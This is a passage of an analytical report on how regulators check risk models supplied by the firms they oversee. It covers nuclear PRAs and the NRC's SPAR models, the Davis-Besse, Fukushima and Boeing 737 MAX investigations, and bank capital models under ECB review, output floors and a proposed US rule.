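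A full team of about five to eight people would spend the equivalent of a week preparing and then a week at the plant. They would start from the operator's own assessment of its PRA.

NRC staff wrote blunt comments in the margins of a draft. In one, they wrote that the few self-assessments so far had simply given "the licensee's grade for itself". In another, they wrote that on the few occasions when someone had questioned reviewers' qualifications, updated résumés had followed. These remarks were informal, and the NRC endorsed a later version of the document in full.

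Peer review is more like the carbon developer's paid auditor than the Hyundai and Kia audits, in which the auditors could not see the original results. But few people outside the industry know enough about PRAs to replace the peer reviewers. Reviewers from other companies have a reason to be strict, since an accident at one plant would hurt every operator, but they may be lenient with colleagues who could later review their own company's model. They are probably good at finding honest errors but less likely to challenge an assumption that suits the whole industry.

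### The NRC's own models

The NRC's Standardized Plant Analysis Risk (SPAR) models grew out of two sets of simple event trees from the early 1980s. The NRC's *Status of the Standardized Plant Analysis Risk Models* counts 75 SPAR models in 2015, covering all 99 plants. Staff use them mainly to judge how serious an incident or rule violation was. The models share a standard structure, so an analyst can move between plants without learning a new system. They rely largely on industry-average data.

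In some ways the NRC sets lower requirements for its own models than for operators' models. The *Standardized Plant Analysis Risk (SPAR) Model Quality Assurance Plan* (2013) generally aims for the lowest category in the consensus standard, and states that some models will not meet all of it. The agency wrote its first such plan in 2006, the same year its inspector general found that it lacked formal controls over changes to its models. Staff aim to make major updates to 10 to 12 models a year, which would update each model every six to eight years, but they completed only six in the 2015 fiscal year.

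NRC staff benchmark a SPAR model against the operator's PRA, if the operator provides the results. They compare the total core damage frequency, the risk from each type of initiating event and the combinations of failures that contribute most. After benchmarking in 2005, about 80% of SPAR core damage frequencies were within a factor of two of the operators' figures. The NRC attributed most of the remaining differences to its use of industry averages where operators used data from their own plants.

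### Disagreement over serious safety findings

The two sets of models agree much less about serious breaches of safety rules. *Atomic Speedometers* (Lochbaum, 2015) compares their estimates of how much each problem increased core damage frequency. It covers the yellow and red findings issued since 2000, which are the two highest-risk grades on the NRC's scale of green, white, yellow and red. Lochbaum wrote it for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, while director of its nuclear safety project.

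| Finding | NRC estimate divided by operator's estimate |
|---|---|
| Oconee, standby shutdown facility | 2 |
| Indian Point 2, steam generator leak | 4.3 |
| Browns Ferry, cooling valve, high figure | 4.4 |
| Palo Verde, voids in emergency cooling pipes | 6.6 |
| Arkansas Nuclear One, flooding | 6.9 |
| Fort Calhoun, trip contactor | 7.1 |
| Arkansas Nuclear One, dropped generator part, unit 1 | 12.5 |
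| Arkansas Nuclear One, dropped generator part, unit 2 | 15.6 |
| Fort Calhoun, flooding | 38 |
| Monticello, flooding | 40 |
| Browns Ferry, cooling valve, low figure | 100 |
| Watts Bar, flooding | 779 |

The NRC's estimate was higher than the operator's in every row, by a median factor of about ten. Lochbaum concluded that the models were useless for regulation until they agreed more closely.

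However, the way Lochbaum chose the findings would make the NRC's estimates look high even if neither side were biased. Suppose every problem has the same true risk, and each side's estimate is equally likely to be ten times too high, correct or ten times too low. If the NRC's estimate decides the grade, only problems the NRC overestimates will be graded as serious. For those, the NRC's estimate will be one, ten or 100 times the operator's, with a median of ten. Problems that the operator rated as more serious than the NRC did would tend to be green or white, so they wouldn't appear in the table. The table's 12 rows also cover only ten events, because two events appear twice.

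The disagreement is still a problem despite the selection, because if two estimates of the same risk differ by a factor of 779, at least one of them is wrong by a factor of about 28 or more.

Two models can give similar estimates of a whole plant's risk even when their estimates for a particular problem are far apart. In the example above, suppose an inspector discovers that both generators were out of order for a month. The added risk over that month is 0.03 ÷ 12 × 0.1, or 1 in 4,000. If the operator assumes that staff would have failed to start the pump only one time in 100, the added risk is 1 in 40,000. The same change would lower a plant total of 1 in 20,000 per year by only 13%, because most of the risk comes from other sequences.

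The operator also has a stronger reason to argue for favourable assumptions after a serious finding, because a worse grade brings more inspections. But honest analysts could also disagree about how well staff would have coped. Floods account for three of the four largest ratios, and estimates of rare floods are uncertain. In 2015 only 22 of the 75 SPAR models covered fires and external hazards such as floods, so the NRC's analysts probably had to make many of the flood assumptions themselves.

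To separate strategy from error and selection, a researcher would need both sides' estimates for all findings, including green and white ones. It would also help to know whether operators changed their assumptions after learning of a problem, and whether they changed them most when the NRC's estimate was near the boundary between two grades.

### The proposal to replace SPAR

In 2016, the NRC considered giving up its own risk models, called SPAR, mainly because of their annual cost. From January to July, staff compared three options: running operators' models themselves, accepting results that operators had calculated, and keeping SPAR. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Evaluation of Proposed NRC Modifications to the Probabilistic Risk Assessment Process* (2017) describes this comparison.

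The industry preferred to supply results, but a steering committee of senior NRC managers told staff to stop evaluating that option because it would compromise the agency's independence.

Running the operators' models would have let the NRC keep some independence, since its staff could have changed the assumptions. But operators use at least four different software packages, which staff would have had to learn. The staff estimated that running the operators' models would cost $6.5 million to $16.9 million in 2019, compared with $5.4 million for SPAR. By 2025, they expected the costs to fall to $4.9 million to $6.6 million for the operators' models and $4.5 million for SPAR. The committee also dropped this option for operating reactors.

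These figures are rough. Operators were reluctant to share detailed cost information, so staff used public data on wages. Another NRC office had estimated the cost of SPAR at $3 million for 2017, but the two offices did not work together on their estimates. The agency never finalised the study.

The inspector general found the objections to operators' models credible but criticised the NRC for not documenting its work. Without a formal record, the agency might have to repeat the analysis the next time someone raised the idea. The inspector general recommended that the agency document the results with reliable cost data, and NRC managers agreed.

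The NRC spends $5.4 million a year on its own risk models for about 100 reactors, or roughly $54,000 per reactor. This seems cheap for a check on decisions about core damage, although the NRC's models are simpler than the operators'.

### Does more detail make an estimate better?

Operators say their models describe plants in better detail and that the NRC's SPAR model tends to exaggerate risk. In January 2017 one operator asked the NRC to grade safety problems with the operator's model whenever it differed significantly from SPAR, was peer-reviewed and was more detailed.

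The operators have a good case on ordinary plant risk. NRC staff agree that operators' models are generally more detailed. A SPAR model based on industry averages will overstate the risk of losing power at a plant with unusually reliable generators and understate it at a plant with unusually poor ones, so plant data should sometimes raise the estimate.

NRC staff replied that a lack of detail doesn't necessarily make an estimate too high. They said the two sides' results differed largely because of input assumptions and the conditions each analysis took as given, not because of the models themselves. SPAR is also more sophisticated in some areas, including its treatment of common-cause failures and losses of grid power.

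More detail also gives a modeller more choices. Suppose an operator adds two more backup measures to the earlier example, and staff fail at each of the three measures one time in ten. If the modeller treats the failures as independent, the estimated chance that all three fail is one in 1,000. But a crew that misreads the situation may get all three wrong, and if that happens one time in 50, the true figure is about 20 times higher. The estimate can therefore be far too low even if the added measures are real and the PRA describes them accurately.

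An operator's model therefore probably describes how its plant is built and normally runs more accurately than the NRC's model does. In a dispute over a serious finding, the NRC needs to examine the few assumptions that make the two models' results differ. Peer reviewers will usually have checked the operator's model before the problem occurred, so their approval doesn't show whether those assumptions are right.

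### Benchmarking and independence

Benchmarking the NRC's SPAR models against operators' models improves SPAR because operators know their plants better than the NRC does. A large difference can show that the NRC's model omits a pump or uses an outdated procedure. The NRC and the industry's Electric Power Research Institute also study technical questions that account for important differences between the models.

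But two models can also agree because one is partly based on the other. Dennis, Campbell and Helton write in *Confirmatory Thermal-Hydraulic Analysis to Support Success Criteria in NRC's PRA Models* that SPAR's success criteria are largely based on those in operators' PRAs. A success criterion specifies what equipment is enough to prevent core damage, such as one working generator out of two.

Suppose the plant in the earlier example actually needs both generators. The chance of losing adequate power after a grid failure is then about 6%, not 0.24%. If the NRC has copied the operator's criterion, the two models will agree, but both will understate that chance by a factor of 25. Both models could also omit damage that nobody had noticed, such as the corrosion workers found in the reactor lid at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 2002.

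The NRC checks some success criteria with its own simulations of how reactors heat up and cool down, which makes this kind of shared error less likely. But it has taken fire models for some plants from the operators' PRAs, combining similar sequences to make the models easier to use. Even a separate NRC project to model an accident's full consequences started with information that an operator volunteered, although staff changed some of it to fit their own assumptions and methods.

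The regulator has to get facts about pipes and procedures from the operator, but it can make its own judgements about success criteria, human error and common-cause failure. It could also record its estimate before seeing the operator's, then note which model changed and why. If SPAR nearly always moved towards the operators' figures, the agreement in 2005 would be weaker evidence that both models were right.

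### Licensing and oversight in 2026

The NRC is reducing routine inspections. According to the NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*, changes adopted in March 2026, combined with earlier and proposed ones, reduce baseline inspection hours by 38%. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* reports a drop from 2,018 to 1,245 hours a year. The NRC argues that plant performance has clearly improved since 2000. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) notes that the agency still expects to station at least two resident inspectors at every operating reactor.

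Better performance is a reasonable argument for fewer inspections. But inspectors also find the problems that the two models are then used to assess, and they may notice where a plant differs from its PRA.

PRAs will matter more for some new reactors. In June 2026 the NRC issued *Guidance for Technology-Inclusive Risk-Informed Change Evaluation*, which endorses an industry method for evaluating changes to plants licensed under a newer approach. PolicyRisk's *NRC Issues New Risk-Informed Change Guide* reports that these plants' licences will depend on a PRA more than licences under the older rules do. An optimistic PRA could therefore affect the licence's initial requirements and later requests to change it.

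Outside scrutiny of new designs is also narrowing. PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Safety Panel Trims Agenda After New Order* reports that the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety will limit its licensing reviews to issues that are truly novel and noteworthy. The NRC has proposed licensing rules that its chairman, Ho Nieh, said would remove "unnecessary conservatism". Removing precautions that do no good would save money without reducing safety, but the evidence that a precaution is unnecessary will often come from the applicant's own PRA. Some applicants now use AI to draft licensing documents.

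The NRC is still working out how to review these PRAs. In August 2026 it reissued for trial use *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Non-Light Water Reactor Risk-Informed Activities* (2026), which covers designs not cooled by ordinary water. It also asked for comments on *Evaluations of Risk Assessments for Risk-Informed Decision-Making for Regulatory Applications* (2026), draft guidance for its own reviewers.

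Such designs have far less operating experience than conventional reactors, so neither side has much data on how often the equipment fails. In 2015, the NRC's five SPAR models for new reactors were all for designs cooled by ordinary water. An independent model would be especially valuable for the other designs, but harder for the NRC to build without borrowing the developer's assumptions.

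## What investigations of safety failures found

In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse reactor found corrosion that neither the operator's risk analysis nor the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's had allowed for. Investigators later obtained the emails, inspection videos and calculations behind both analyses, so they could trace how the estimates went wrong. Inquiries into the Fukushima meltdowns and two Boeing 737 MAX crashes produced similarly detailed records.

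### Davis-Besse's inspection record

In early 2001, cracks were found at the Oconee plant in South Carolina around some nozzles, the tubes through which control rods enter the reactor vessel. If a crack ran all the way round, the nozzle could shoot out of the vessel's lid and let cooling water escape. In August the NRC asked operators of similar reactors to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait. Inspection required a shutdown, and Davis-Besse's operator, FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company (FENOC), wanted to wait for a refuelling stop the next spring.

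FENOC told the NRC that staff had inspected 65 of the 69 nozzles in 1996 and found no leaks. It argued that no crack could have started before May 1996 and that, even in the worst case, a crack would take seven and a half years to outgrow a safe size, so none would become dangerous before late 2003.

The inspection figures were wrong. The appeals court opinion in the criminal case against David Geisen, a FENOC engineering manager, includes a government expert's count of the nozzles visible on the inspection videos (copy filed by the NRC, 2010).

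| Inspection | Nozzles FENOC said it had viewed | Nozzles visible on video | Visible well enough for the inspection the NRC wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 65 | 51 | 28 |
| 1998 | 50 | 43 | 18 |
| 2000 | 45 | 23 | 5 |

By 2000, boric acid deposits from the cooling water hid much of the lid, but the first draft of FENOC's reply said that staff had inspected 95% of the nozzles that year. An engineer who had seen the deposits questioned the figure, and it was changed to "majority". A contractor asked what that meant and was told 90%. The engineer objected again, but eventually signed off on a letter that still overstated how thorough the inspections were.

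FENOC based its risk figures on this record, and they looked cautious. In slides for a November meeting, FENOC (2001) put the core damage frequency at 36 in a million per year under its most pessimistic assumptions, or 68 in a million if staff also failed to respond correctly half the time. The figure was 2.1 in a million under assumptions FENOC called more realistic. The NRC normally refuses changes that add more than 10 in a million, so whether the risk fell below that limit depended on which defensible assumptions the reader preferred.

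FENOC also assumed that any nozzle it could not inspect in 1998 or 2000 had cracked as soon as the reactor restarted in 1996. This assumption was pessimistic about cracks but did not account for other kinds of damage.

### The NRC's estimate and the delayed shutdown

The NRC made its own estimate, which GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) reconstructs. (The General Accounting Office, or GAO, audits federal agencies for Congress.) The NRC put the chance that a nozzle would fail and cause a loss of cooling water at 1 in 50 per year, partly from information FENOC supplied. It then took FENOC's figure of 0.0027 for the chance that such a leak would damage the core:

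0.02 × 0.0027 = 0.000054 per year

That is 54 in a million per year. The NRC reported that the seven weeks of extra operation under discussion added a probability of about 5 in a million, although seven weeks at the yearly rate comes closer to 7 in a million. The larger problem was that the operator supplied one of the two numbers in the regulator's check and part of the other.

NRC staff had concluded in September that the plant met only one of five safety principles. On 21 November they sent the commissioners a draft order to shut it down. FENOC then offered to lower the reactor's operating temperature by 7°F, assign someone to start emergency cooling, and shut down by 16 February. One NRC official called the measures "window dressing", and the NRC later learned that the person assigned to emergency cooling would also have other duties. The agency dropped the order within days and did not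 write down its reasons until a year later.

After the shutdown, workers found a pineapple-sized cavity in the lid. Acid had eaten through about 15 cm of steel, leaving a stainless steel lining less than 1 cm thick, which had begun to bulge and crack. They discovered the cavity only because a nozzle moved during repairs.

### GAO's criticism and the NRC's reply

GAO's consultants concluded that the NRC had underestimated the risk, mainly by leaving out corrosion, and had not calculated how uncertain its estimate was. They thought the NRC should have expected corrosion, since it had occurred at French plants and been measured in industry tests. An internal NRC memo from 1994 said that leaks through a cracked nozzle could corrode the lid, but described the process as slow. GAO added that even the flawed estimate, 54 in a million per year, was more than five times the level the NRC normally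 accepts.

The NRC (2004) replied that this was an intermediate step, because nobody had proposed running the plant for a year. Averaged over the year, seven weeks of operation added about 5 in a million to the risk, which was within its guidelines. The NRC is right that the chance of an accident depends on how long the danger lasts, but under this method a fault that added 1 in 1,000 per year would also pass if it lasted less than four days. The NRC's staff seem to have been less sure at the time. An undated draft of the NRC's *Status of the Staff's Review of FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company's (FENOC's) Bulletin* concedes that the delay could push the risk above the normal guidelines, but says it posed no undue risk to the public.

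On corrosion, the NRC replied that any risk assessment assumes complete and accurate information from the operator. Its staff had understood that FENOC had tried to clean the lid, and leaks at six similar plants had left only small, dry crystals that did no damage. The NRC also noted that a December shutdown would have revealed the same cavity.

The NRC's inspector general had separately concluded that the NRC made the decision largely to spare FENOC expense. Meserve (2003), in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, rejected this conclusion on behalf of the commissioners. The relevant experts had all agreed that the delay raised no significant safety concern, and the nozzle cracks were later found to be within the range they had predicted. Meserve called it "Monday-morning quarterbacking" to judge the decision by corrosion that nobody at the NRC knew about.

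Meserve's defence is reasonable for the risk that the NRC modelled. The NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) put the added probability of core damage at 6 in 1,000, about 1,200 times the 2001 figure. The two are not directly comparable, since the later analysis also includes faulty pumps and a drain that debris could have clogged. The preliminary version (NRC, September 2004) covered a whole year. Even with a better estimate of crack growth, most of the difference would have remained.

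The NRC's belief about boric acid was an honest mistake, though the agency had the information to avoid it, whereas FENOC's inspection claims were false. FENOC agreed to pay $28 million and admitted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC, according to the Department of Justice's *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million* (2006). The penalty reflected the revenue FENOC had gained from the delay. A penalty set that way would be a weak deterrent by itself, but the plant also stayed shut for two years.

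Individual intent was harder to establish. A jury convicted Geisen on three of the counts and acquitted a contractor, and the trial judge called Geisen's case close. The Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Memorandum and Order* (2011) records that Geisen still won a separate case before the NRC's own tribunal.

### Fukushima's tsunami estimates

Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) made its own tsunami estimates for the Fukushima Daiichi plant. The original 1960s design assumed a wave of 3.1 metres, based on one that reached a nearby port in 1960. In 2002 TEPCO recalculated the height as 5.7 metres, using a method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers, and reported the result to the regulator.

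That method started from the historical record, which contained no great tsunami-producing earthquake in the deep trench off Fukushima. The low estimate therefore depended on assuming that such an earthquake would not happen there. Later in 2002, a government earthquake research body said one could happen anywhere along the trench.

In 2008 TEPCO's engineers modelled the tsunami that would follow if the source of a destructive 1896 earthquake were moved south to the sea off Fukushima. The calculated wave reached 15.7 metres, while the main reactor buildings at the Fukushima Daiichi plant stood only 10 metres above the sea. Managers asked the civil engineers' society to study the question further and left the plant's defences as they were. TEPCO gave the regulator the 15.7-metre figure on 7 March 2011. Four days later, a tsunami about 15 metres high at its peak flooded the plant and knocked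 out most of its backup power, and three reactors melted down.

A commission appointed by Japan's parliament concluded in 2012 that the Fukushima nuclear disaster was man-made and that TEPCO and its regulators had colluded to avoid stricter rules. It also criticised the power companies' part in writing the method used to estimate tsunami heights. The government's investigation committee also blamed TEPCO and the regulators, but put more weight on their failure to prepare for events beyond their assumptions. The parliamentary commission could not rule out that the earthquake had damaged one reactor before the tsunami arrived, while the government committee found no evidence that it had. If the shaking did contribute, a correct tsunami estimate alone would not have prevented all the damage.

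TEPCO initially defended its inaction by calling the 2008 tsunami calculation hypothetical. Later in 2012, it conceded that it could have prepared better and that it had feared new safety measures would lead to lawsuits and public alarm. Japanese courts still acquitted its former executives of criminal negligence, finding that the forecast had not been reliable enough for them to foresee such a wave. The Supreme Court upheld the acquittals in 2025.

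The 5.7-metre figure could remain in use without anyone falsifying anything. It was probably defensible in early 2002. By 2008 TEPCO had a result nearly three times as high, but its request for more research kept the lower figure in use. That is close to permissible-assumption gaming, although the managers may have sincerely doubted the new forecast. Withholding the result for almost three years is harder to defend, because it prevented the regulator from assessing the calculation.

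### The Boeing 737 MAX

Crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 killed 346 people aboard two Boeing 737 MAX airliners. In both, a faulty sensor triggered the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software designed to push the nose down when it was too high.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets a manufacturer's employees do part of its certification work. Boeing's engineers wrote the safety analysis for MCAS, and other Boeing employees, acting for the FAA, reviewed much of the work. The FAA could still examine anything itself, but its staff could do this well only if they knew what had changed.

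The analysis rated each possible failure by its consequences. Boeing rated an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two levels below "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and counter it within about four seconds. Under a catastrophic rating, Boeing could not have let MCAS depend on one sensor. The assumption about pilots therefore affected the aircraft's design as well as its estimated risk.

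FAA guidance supported Boeing's assumption about how pilots would respond to the fault, and Boeing had tested pilots in a simulator. But the US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that the tests had reproduced only the movement of the tail. In the accidents, the failed sensor also made the control column shake and set off conflicting warnings about speed and altitude, so the fault was much harder to recognise.

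Boeing also had evidence against the assumption. In a 2012 simulator session, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic. A US House committee reported in 2020 that Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew of this but did not tell the agency.

In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move the tail about four times as far. An international panel of aviation regulators found that the FAA never received a complete account of the revised system. In a $2.5 billion settlement in 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group that set training requirements about how far MCAS had changed. A jury later acquitted one of them. The assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds, by contrast, was an accepted convention that proved wrong.

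After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime if nobody fixed MCAS. It warned pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing revised the software, but the second crash came before the fix was ready. As at Davis-Besse, the regulator had a worrying estimate of its own and accepted the risk for a limited time.

### What case reports can and cannot establish

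These cases do not show how often self-supplied models fail, because investigators don't hold inquiries into sound analyses. According to GAO, the NRC makes about 1,500 licensing decisions a year. GAO studied one of them closely, which is not enough to estimate what share rest on a false record.

Investigators also know which warning came true. A large company's files will contain many alarming calculations, and most of the events they describe never happen. To judge how clear TEPCO's warning was, we would need to know how often similar calculations proved wrong. GAO was careful about this and said it questioned the process behind the decision to let Davis-Besse run, but not necessarily the decision itself.

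Comparing an operator with another that had similar evidence can reduce hindsight bias. At the Tokai nuclear plant, farther down the coast from Fukushima, a different company raised the wall around its cooling pumps after the local government published a higher tsunami estimate. The 2011 wave was higher than the old wall but lower than the new one, and two of the plant's three emergency generators kept running. So at least one operator acted on such evidence before the disaster, although its wall was a much smaller project than the one Fukushima needed.

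Case reports are more useful than statistical studies for showing how a wrong figure gets past review. A statistical study might find that operators report less risk when a shutdown would be expensive, but it would not show that a nozzle count changed between drafts, that a colleague objected and then signed, or that the NRC's estimate relied on FENOC's figures.

The cases also show that reviewers could have asked to see the inspection evidence in full. On 8 November 2001, Geisen played inspection videos for NRC staff. One of them testified that Geisen skipped through the 1996 and 1998 tapes and did not show the 2000 tape, which he said was even worse. Geisen disputed part of this account, saying he had shown the whole 1996 tape. The NRC employee watched the tapes again in 2002 and saw far more boric acid than FENOC had led the agency to expect. Watching them in full before the decision would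 have taken a few hours and required no risk model.

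## What happened when regulators restricted or replaced the models

Checking a large bank's risk models takes much longer than watching a few inspection tapes. Since 2016, bank regulators have tried increasingly severe remedies: correcting the models, limiting how far a model can lower a capital requirement, proposing to replace models with standard formulas, and running a model of their own. These reforms also provide evidence about the old models.

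### The European Central Bank's review

In 2016 the ECB began checking whether the models already in use at the largest euro-area banks followed the rules. Its *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021) describes 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks. Inspectors covered nearly all the market-risk models. There were too many credit models to inspect them all, so they chose the ones that covered the most lending or seemed to perform worst. All the teams used the same methods, and other experts compared their reports so that banks with similar faults would get similar findings.

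The inspectors made more than 5,800 findings, about 30% of them in the two most severe grades. The ECB estimates that its corrections, together with model changes it approved during the review, raised risk-weighted assets for the models examined by about €275 billion, or 12%. At the minimum ratio of 8%, that increase requires €22 billion more capital. Market risk accounted for only €11 billion of the increase in risk-weighted assets, according to *ECB's Trim found 900 flaws with 31 banks' market risk models*.

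The 12% is a poor guide to how far banks' models understated risk in general. The ECB picked some models because they looked weak, so the figure is too high for the rest. But it also leaves out the changes some banks made when they fixed or gave up their models before the inspectors arrived. The ECB designed its immediate corrections for errors that made the requirement too low or too uncertain, so honest errors in both directions would also have produced an increase.

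Some of the errors the ECB described were ordinary mistakes in calculating default rates. In one example, a bank's number of borrowers grows from 500 to 2,400 over seven years, while its yearly default rate falls from 5% to 2.3%. The rules require the average of the seven yearly rates, which is 3.1%. Several banks instead divided all their defaults by all their borrowers, which gives 2.7% because it gives more weight to the later years, when the default rate was lower. Other banks included customers who had no loan or credit line and so were less likely to default.

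The choice of years can matter more. In another of the ECB's examples, the average default rate is 1.6% over 13 years that include a crisis and 0.8% over the last five. For the €10 million loan from the opening section, the formula used at the time gives capital requirements of €913,000 and €720,000. Five years was the legal minimum, so a bank that wanted a low PD could pick the short window and claim to have followed the rule. Inspectors could object that the window had to include bad years.

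These findings do not show that banks made the mistakes deliberately. The ECB attributes some findings to unclear rules or to countries interpreting them differently, and dividing total defaults by total borrowers is an easy mistake to make in good faith. The review did not test whether banks short of capital made more of these mistakes.

The review was also less forceful where banks had the most discretion. The ECB tended to order changes where the rules prescribed a calculation, but where the rules let a bank design its own approach, it often told the bank to document, analyse or justify what it had done. A bank that had gamed a permitted assumption could therefore keep the assumption by justifying it well enough.

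The ECB concluded that banks could keep using their models if they fixed the faults. In an ECB (2021) press release, Andrea Enria, who chaired its supervisory board, said the review had confirmed that banks across the euro area could apply such models consistently. The results for market risk give this some support because they were mixed. Of the 30 banks' VaR multipliers, the ECB raised about half, lowered eight and left the others unchanged.

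### Floors under inputs and outputs

Fixing models one at a time is slow, and a bank can make new optimistic choices in the next version. A capital floor limits how far a model can lower a bank's capital requirement, and no one has to show what is wrong with the model.

An input floor is the lowest figure a bank may enter in the capital formula. Under the Basel Committee's current standards, a company's probability of default can't be below 0.05%, and a bank that estimates its own loss given default (LGD) for an unsecured corporate loan must use at least 25%. Required capital is proportional to LGD, so a bank that estimates 20% has to hold a quarter more capital than its estimate would require. The Committee no longer allows banks to estimate LGD for loans to the largest companies or to other banks.

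These floors affect only extremely low estimates. A bank that reports a PD of 0.38% for a company whose true PD is 0.49% is still far above the floor. Even the badly understated PDs in the safest quarter of the German loans averaged just above it.

The ECB used much higher floors as a temporary remedy. Where it had general doubts about a bank's loss-given-default estimates for large borrowers, it required at least the standard values from the foundation approach, which were 45% for most unsecured loans. In its simulations, these floors brought banks' estimates closer together, but a floor narrows the spread whether or not the estimates above it are right.

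The output floor applies to a bank's total risk-weighted assets, which can't be less than 72.5% of what the standardised approach would give. If the standardised result is 100 and the bank's models give 60, the bank must use 72.5. If the models give 80, the floor has no effect. The table shows how the floor affects banks that model their risk honestly and banks that understate it, when the standardised result is 100.

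| True risk | Model result | Result after the floor | Error that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | 72.5 | 12.5 too high |
| 90 | 60 | 72.5 | 17.5 too low |
| 90 | 75 | 75 | 15 too low |

The floor corrects less than half of the understatement in the second row and none of it in the third, because the bank there kept its figure just above 72.5. Only the bank in the first row, which is honest and has unusually safe loans, ends up with too much capital.

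Because the floor applies to a bank's total, a cautious model for one type of loan can offset an optimistic model for another. Suppose a bank's mortgages and company loans each have a standardised result of 50. If its models give 45 for the mortgages and 28 for the company loans, the total is 73% of the standardised total and the floor has no effect, even though the figure for company loans alone is only 56%.

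Once a bank is at the floor, it gains nothing by lowering its estimates further or by making them more accurate. A bank above the floor still has an incentive to lower its estimates, and that incentive may become stronger if Colliard's prediction about rising floors is right.

### Replacing the models in the United States

The *Regulatory Capital Rule* (2026), proposed in March by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, would stop the largest American banks from using their own models to calculate capital requirements for credit risk and operational risk. Operational risk covers losses from events such as fraud and system failures. The banks could still use approved models for market risk. *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul Of Capital Framework Part I* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Jones Day, explains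 that trading produces enough data to calibrate a model properly.

The rule was still a proposal on 1 December, when Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, testified that she expected to finalise it shortly but gave no date (EconoTimes, *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*).

The change is less drastic than it sounds, because the largest American banks must already meet the stricter of two capital requirements, one calculated with their own models and the other with a standardised method (Money and Banking, *Courting Crisis*). For nearly all banks, the standardised requirement is the stricter one, according to Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026). In effect, the United States already has an output floor of 100%, so optimistic credit models can't have lowered these banks' requirements much.

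The double calculation allows the banks' models to be compared with the proposed formulas on the same business. The agencies made this comparison for the nine largest banks, and Debevoise's *Federal Banking Agencies' Basel III Endgame Mulligan* (2026) reproduces the results. The figures are risk-weighted assets in billions of dollars. The total includes a smaller category of derivatives risk and some deductions.

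| Type of risk | Current model-based rules | Proposed rules | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 4,890 | 6,165 | +26% |
| Operational | 1,745 | 927 | −47% |
| Market | 453 | 546 | +21% |
| Total | 7,362 | 7,820 | +6% |

The credit result could mean that the banks' models were too optimistic or that the standard weights were too cautious, and only later defaults could show which. For operational risk, the models produced a requirement nearly twice as high as the formula that would replace them, so removing models doesn't always raise the requirement. An FDIC official quoted by Banking Dive doubts that any complex standardised formula can measure operational risk accurately.

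A 72.5% output floor would not have changed these totals, because the model-based figure is 94% of the proposed one overall and 79% for credit risk alone. However, individual banks may be well below those percentages.

### Judgement inside a standard formula

The proposal would still rely on banks' opinions of their borrowers. A loan to a company would get a risk weight of 65% if the bank's rating system classed the company as investment grade, meaning fairly unlikely to default. The agencies estimate that about 53% of the largest banks' corporate lending would qualify. If loans to other companies carry a weight of 100%, the minimum capital for a $10 million loan would be $520,000 for an investment-grade company and $800,000 for any other company.

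So a single judgement could be worth $280,000, far more than the savings from small cuts in PD under the IRB formula. But a bank would gain only by moving companies across the line, so supervisors could look for an unusual number of companies rated just above it, especially at banks short of capital. The proposal would also require banks to use the same ratings in their business decisions, update them at least once a year and have someone independent compare them with outside information.

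The formula would be much less sensitive to risk among safe companies. Under the older IRB formula, a company with a PD of 0.1% needed capital of 2.5% of the loan and one with a PD of 0.38% needed 5.2%. With a 65% weight, both would need 5.2%. Coarse rules usually have this drawback, and it is already worse in the United States, where the current standardised method gives nearly all companies a weight of 100%.

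Bowman said in a statement published by the Federal Reserve (2026) that ending credit models was the proposal's most significant deviation from the Basel standard and would leave American banks with higher charges than foreign ones. Michael Barr, the only Federal Reserve governor to vote against the package, objected to its many deviations that would lower charges. Although the proposals would end the use of credit models, together with related changes they would reduce the largest banks' core capital requirements by about 4.8%, or $42 billion.

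### A cap on market risk

The American proposal treats market risk more leniently than the Basel standard in one respect. Barr noted in a dissent published by the Federal Reserve (2026) that the Basel rules include an output floor for models of market risk. According to Jones Day, the proposal would omit that floor and use the standardised result as a cap. Debevoise says the cap would apply only in certain circumstances.

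Wherever the cap applies, a bank's models can lower its requirement below the standardised result but cannot raise it above that result. If the standardised result is 100 and the models give 60, the bank would use 60. A 72.5% floor applied to market risk alone would instead require 72.5. If the models give 110, the bank would use 100.

The cap would bias the result downward even if every bank were honest. If three banks each have a true risk of 100 and their models give 80, 100 and 120, the estimates are right on average, but the cap cuts the 120 to 100 and lowers the average to about 93. The agencies would presumably respond that the standardised method is deliberately cautious, so few models will exceed it. Market-risk requirements would also rise overall, as the table above shows.

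The backtests for each trading desk would remain, but the profit-and-loss attribution test would be weaker than Basel's. Simpson Thacher notes that failing it would have no automatic consequences for the first three years. Debevoise notes that the agencies would drop the rank-correlation part, leaving only a comparison of the distributions of gains and losses. For example, a desk might gain 3 on Monday, lose 2 on Tuesday and gain 1 on Wednesday, while its risk model gives a gain of 1, a gain of 3 and a loss of 2. The desk would pass because the distributions are identical, even though the model was wrong every day.

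### The Federal Reserve's stress test

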